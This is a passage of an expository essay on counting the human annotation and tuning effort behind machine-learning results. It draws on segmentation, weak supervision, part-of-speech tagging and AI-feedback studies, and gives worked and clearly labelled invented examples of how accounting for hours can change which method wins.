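PET held up better when its developers, Schick and Schütze (2021), tested it without any validation labels in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. PET trains a model on each of several prompts and combines the models, so nobody has to find the best prompt. The combination beat even the best single prompt. On RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with no public labels for tuning, PET came close to non-expert human performance on seven.

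But PET requires people to write the prompts. Schick and Schütze wrote 23 per task and found that four gave nearly the same performance. They point out that people could label more examples in the time it takes to write dozens of prompts. If a prompt takes five minutes to write and a label takes 30 seconds (both figures are invented), four prompts take 20 minutes and ten training labels take five minutes. So even when a method needs no tuning labels, a label count can leave out most of the human work.

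Weak supervision replaces most hand labelling with rules or other cheap, error-prone sources of labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined methods that appeared to need only such labels. On eight English datasets, none of the methods tested did better than the weak labels unless researchers also had a validation set of correctly labelled items for choosing settings. Training a model directly on these validation sets, which contained between 178 and 12,000 items, beat the weakly supervised methods in almost every case.

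The reversal depends on having enough correct labels. With fewer than five per category, COSINE, a leading weakly supervised method, still did better than direct training. With 10 to 20 per category, direct training usually caught up. On the hardest dataset, which involved finding names in text, direct training needed 400 labelled sentences, 0.3 per cent of the number that COSINE used with weak labels.

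As a fairer alternative, Zhu and colleagues used both kinds of data, training a model on the weak labels in the ordinary way and then on the correct ones. This simple method matched the more elaborate ones. With 50 correct labels per category, adding weak supervision before training on the correct labels improved results by less than 1 per cent on six of the eight datasets, compared with using the correct labels alone. Weak labels also take human effort, because someone who knows the task has to write the rules, and labelling a small set by hand may be faster. The results may not extend to languages without strong pre-trained models, where training on a few correct labels would probably help less.

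Computing power can stay hidden in much the same way. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score a team should expect from its best model after trying a given number of settings. They found published comparisons in which a larger or smaller search would have changed the winner. As an invented example, suppose method A always scores 75, while method B scores 80 with one setting in five and 70 with the rest. After $n$ random tries, B's expected best score is

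$$80 - 10 \times 0.8^n.$$

That is 72 after one try and 75.9 after four, so A is better for a team that can make up to three tries, and B is better with more.

The analogy with human effort has limits. Trying 100 settings takes roughly 100 times as much computing as trying one, but all 100 can use the same validation labels. Researchers can estimate the result of a small search from the records of a large one, but they can't recover how a labeller would have worked with less practice. Two hours on the same chip are almost interchangeable, while an hour from the Uspanteko expert was worth more than an hour from the newcomer.

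### Equal hours instead of equal items

The clearest reversal comes from image segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category such as "dog" or "background". In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) compared four kinds of label: the names of the categories in an image, a single click on each category, a squiggle on each, and an outline of every object. The table gives the percentage overlap between the model's segmentation and the correct one.

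| Label | Seconds per image | Score with all 10,582 images | Images labelled in 60 hours | Score after 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 20.0 | 29.8% | 10,582 | 29.8% |
| One click per category | 22.1 | 42.7% | 9,576 | 42.9% |
| One squiggle per category | 34.9 | 49.1% | 6,064 | 40.2% |
| Full outlines | 239.7 | 58.3% | 883 | 22.1% |

Full outlines scored best when the number of images was equal and worst when the hours were equal. At equal hours, squiggles also fell behind clicks, which they had led, by less than three points. The 60-hour budget allowed 20.3 seconds per image for category labels, including time for a tool that estimates where objects are. The tool raised the score for category labels from 29.8 to 32.2 per cent, which didn't change the ranking.

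Bearman and colleagues measured the times for clicks and squiggles but calculated the time for outlines from another project, which reported 79 seconds per object. They also cite an estimate of 54 seconds, which would let annotators outline about 1,270 images in 60 hours instead of 883. A model trained on those outlines would need to score almost twice as high to match the one trained on clicks, so an error in the outline time alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

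Mixing label types gave a better score than using any one of these types alone for a similar annotation time. Fully outlining objects in 100 images and clicking on them in the rest took about 72 hours and gave a score of 53.1 per cent. Outlining objects in every image would have taken about 705 hours and raised the score by five points. The outlines taught the model how far objects extend, so clicks were enough to locate objects in the remaining images.

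The experiment also shows that simulated labels can overstate what people could achieve in the same time. When the researchers replaced human clicks with random points from existing outlines, the score rose from 42.7 to 46.1 per cent. People tend to click on similar parts of objects, so their clicks are less varied than random points.

Later work supports the use of clicks. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) allotted about eight hours of labeling to each kind of label, enough for 1,325 images with clicks or 122 with outlines, and training on clicks again gave better results. But it took its labeling times from Bearman and colleagues, so it doesn't independently check those times. In *From colouring-in to pointillism*, Benenson and Ferrari (2022) measured how quickly and consistently people answer yes-or-no questions about single points. They collected 22.6 million answers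 and found that good segmentation models could be trained on them.

Hidden labour was also a problem in research on part-of-speech tagging. For two decades, researchers had trained taggers from dictionaries that list each word's possible parts of speech, but they had usually extracted those dictionaries from large collections of sentences that experts had already labelled. The method therefore only seemed to avoid the work of labelling sentences. In *Learning a Part-of-Speech Tagger from Two Hours of Annotation*, Garrette and Baldridge (2013) instead had two linguistics students each spend two hours writing a dictionary and two hours labelling sentences, one in Kinyarwanda and the other in Malagasy. Both students also did the two tasks in English.

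| Language and annotator | Simple training: sentences | Simple training: dictionary | Full method: sentences | Full method: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, A | 72% | 63% | 71% | 79% |
| Malagasy, B | 74% | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| English, A | 63% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| English, B | 70% | 69% | 78% | 78% |

With simple training, labelled sentences gave better results than the dictionary in three of the four cases. The full method spread the students' labels to other words in unlabelled text and then removed unlikely labels, and with it the dictionary was at least as good in all four cases. This supports a weaker form of the old claim, that a dictionary is a good use of two hours if the learning method can fill in what the dictionary lacks. In English, replacing the students' work with the same amount of expert labelling raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 per cent, so the earlier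 simulations had overstated what a new project could expect.

Garrette, Mielens and Baldridge (2013), in *Real-World Semi-Supervised Learning of POS-Taggers for Low-Resource Languages*, extended the budget to four hours. Spending all of it on a dictionary still worked best for Kinyarwanda and English, while splitting it evenly between a dictionary and sentences worked best for Malagasy. In English, a novice's dictionary eventually produced a better tagger than an experienced annotator's sentences, so the choice of task could matter more than the annotator's experience.

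The researchers also spent ten hours per language, more than twice the whole annotation budget, building programs that break words into meaningful parts. The program did not improve results for English, but it helped for Kinyarwanda, which has much more complex word forms, when there were few labels. Garrette and colleagues suspect that labelling more words would still be the better use of the time, but recommend using such a program if one already exists.

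### Labour inherited from models and datasets

That recommendation depends on who has to do the ten hours of work. For a team that finds a finished program online, it costs almost nothing. In a marginal account, a project counts only the new human time it needs, given what already exists. In a cumulative account, it also counts some of the earlier labour it relies on. If $L_i$ is the labour behind an inherited resource and $w_i$ is the share charged to the project, then

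$$T_{\text{cumulative}} = T_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i L_i.$$

Bearman and colleagues counted one source of earlier labeling and left out another. Their tool for locating objects had learned from 291 hand-drawn boxes, so they added the estimated 49.5 minutes spent drawing them, or 0.28 seconds per image, to their budget. They left out the time spent labeling data for the ImageNet model from which they started training. They used that same starting model for all four kinds of label they compared, so adding its labeling time to each would not change the ranking at equal total hours.

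The choice mattered more when Bearman and colleagues compared their results with a rival method. The rival scored 40.6 per cent with about 67 hours of category labels, while clicks scored 43.6 per cent with 79 hours. But the rival's developers had also labelled 60,000 background images, which Bearman and colleagues estimated took another 333 hours. With these included, the rival required five times as much labelling time as clicks. They did not count a further 700,000 images that were freely available from ImageNet, which would have added 194 hours at one second per image.

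AI feedback raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a language model rather than people chose between outputs, and the resulting systems did about as well as those trained on human preferences. The model's judgements took little new human time but still depended on earlier human work, because the model had learned from text that people wrote, and models of this kind are often trained further on human demonstrations and preferences.

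The marginal account is the right one for a team deciding what to buy next. When Banerjee's team compared $100 of synthetic preferences with human ones, the labour behind the judge model was already complete, so choosing human labels would not have reduced that labour.

The cumulative account is necessary when a paper claims that a method replaces human labour. The *RLTHF* experiment, for example, used labels that had been cleaned using the full set of human judgements, so the full set should count towards its human effort. The cumulative account is also necessary when a paper claims that AI feedback would work in a language or profession that has no competent judge model, because someone would first have to create the data to train one.

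Dividing the labour behind a general-purpose model is harder. Suppose people spent 50,000 hours training a judge model and 10,000 projects use it. Divided equally, that is five hours per project, but it would be 500 if only 100 projects used the model. These numbers are invented, and a real project would rarely know the total hours or how many other projects use the model. It is more useful to name the model and describe any known human data behind it in a separate entry than to add a speculative number to the project's own hours.

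For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a large language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Many of the answers came from online communities, and the researchers wrote others themselves. The oversight budget excludes the time forum users spent writing, but includes the time spent searching, selecting, editing and writing new answers. If the team had considered 20 candidates for each of 750 answers and spent one minute on each candidate (invented figures), selection alone would have taken 250 hours. The result shows that a strong pre-trained model may need few examples, but the number of examples doesn't measure the work of finding or writing them.

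### When disclosure would change a conclusion

Suppose method A beats method B by $g$ points when both train on $n$ items. Each item takes $m_A$ minutes for A and $m_B$ for B. The methods also need fixed times of $F_A$ and $F_B$, which here include labels for tuning. In the total time that A used, B could have collected

$$n_B = \frac{F_A + m_A n - F_B}{m_B}$$

items. If every doubling of B's data adds $\delta$ points, B overtakes A when

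$$\delta \log_2\!\left(\frac{n_B}{n}\right) > g.$$

When $g$ is small, even a modest difference in time can change the winner, as when two sets of book-summary data tied until human time was counted, and one turned out to need a third less. When $m_A/m_B$ is large, B gets many more items for the same time. A large fixed effort can change the result in either direction, and it matters most when $n$ is small. If A needs less time per item and less preparation, reporting all the effort only increases its lead.

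The formula assumes that B keeps improving at a steady rate, which may not hold over a wide range. In the segmentation study, full outlines scored 15.6 points higher than clicks when all the images were used. To catch up within the 705 hours that the outlines would have taken, clicks would need about 113,000 images and a gain of 4.6 points per doubling. Nobody ran that test. Bearman and colleagues compared the methods at 60 hours each by reducing the outline data, so their result doesn't show which label is best for a team with 700 hours.

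In an invented comparison of two ways to train a summariser, method A uses corrections that take six minutes each, and method B uses error markings that take two minutes each. With 2,000 items, A scores 74 and B scores 71, and each doubling of B's data adds 2.5 points. Preparing instructions and training annotators takes 20 hours for A and 40 for B. B also needs 1,500 extra markings, or 50 hours of work, to tune its settings, while A uses standard settings.

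| What the comparison counts | Hours available to each method | Training items for B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | Not counted | 2,000 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Time per training item | 200 | 6,000 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Preparation as well | 220 | 5,400 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Tuning labels as well | 220 | 3,900 | 74.0 | 73.4 |

A wins when the paper counts only items, B wins when it also counts the minutes per item, and A wins again when it includes the tuning labels. A paper that reported the time per item but not the tuning labels would therefore still be misleading, because it would show B winning.

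The last three rows are also too close to show a reliable winner if repeated training runs differ by a point. The final result also depends on how much each doubling of the dataset adds to the score. B would draw level if each doubling added 3.1 points instead of 2.5. Researchers need to report scores for at least two dataset sizes, as well as the hours, to make this calculation possible.

With a larger initial gap, counting hours would not have changed the result. If A had led by eight points, B would have needed more than nine times as many items to overtake it, and even in the most favourable row it has only three times as many. The result can also depend on scale. If both methods trained on 20,000 items and the three-point gap and the learning rate stayed the same, B would win by 0.8 points even after counting the 90 hours spent on its preparation and tuning labels, because they would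 be a small part of a budget of about 2,000 hours.

Finally, suppose B's 1,500 tuning labels came from an existing public dataset. In a marginal account, B saves 50 hours and wins by 0.6 points. In a cumulative account, which counts all the labels toward B's effort, A wins by the same amount. B is the better choice for a team that can use the public dataset, but A is better for a team working in a language without one, because that team would have to make the labels itself.
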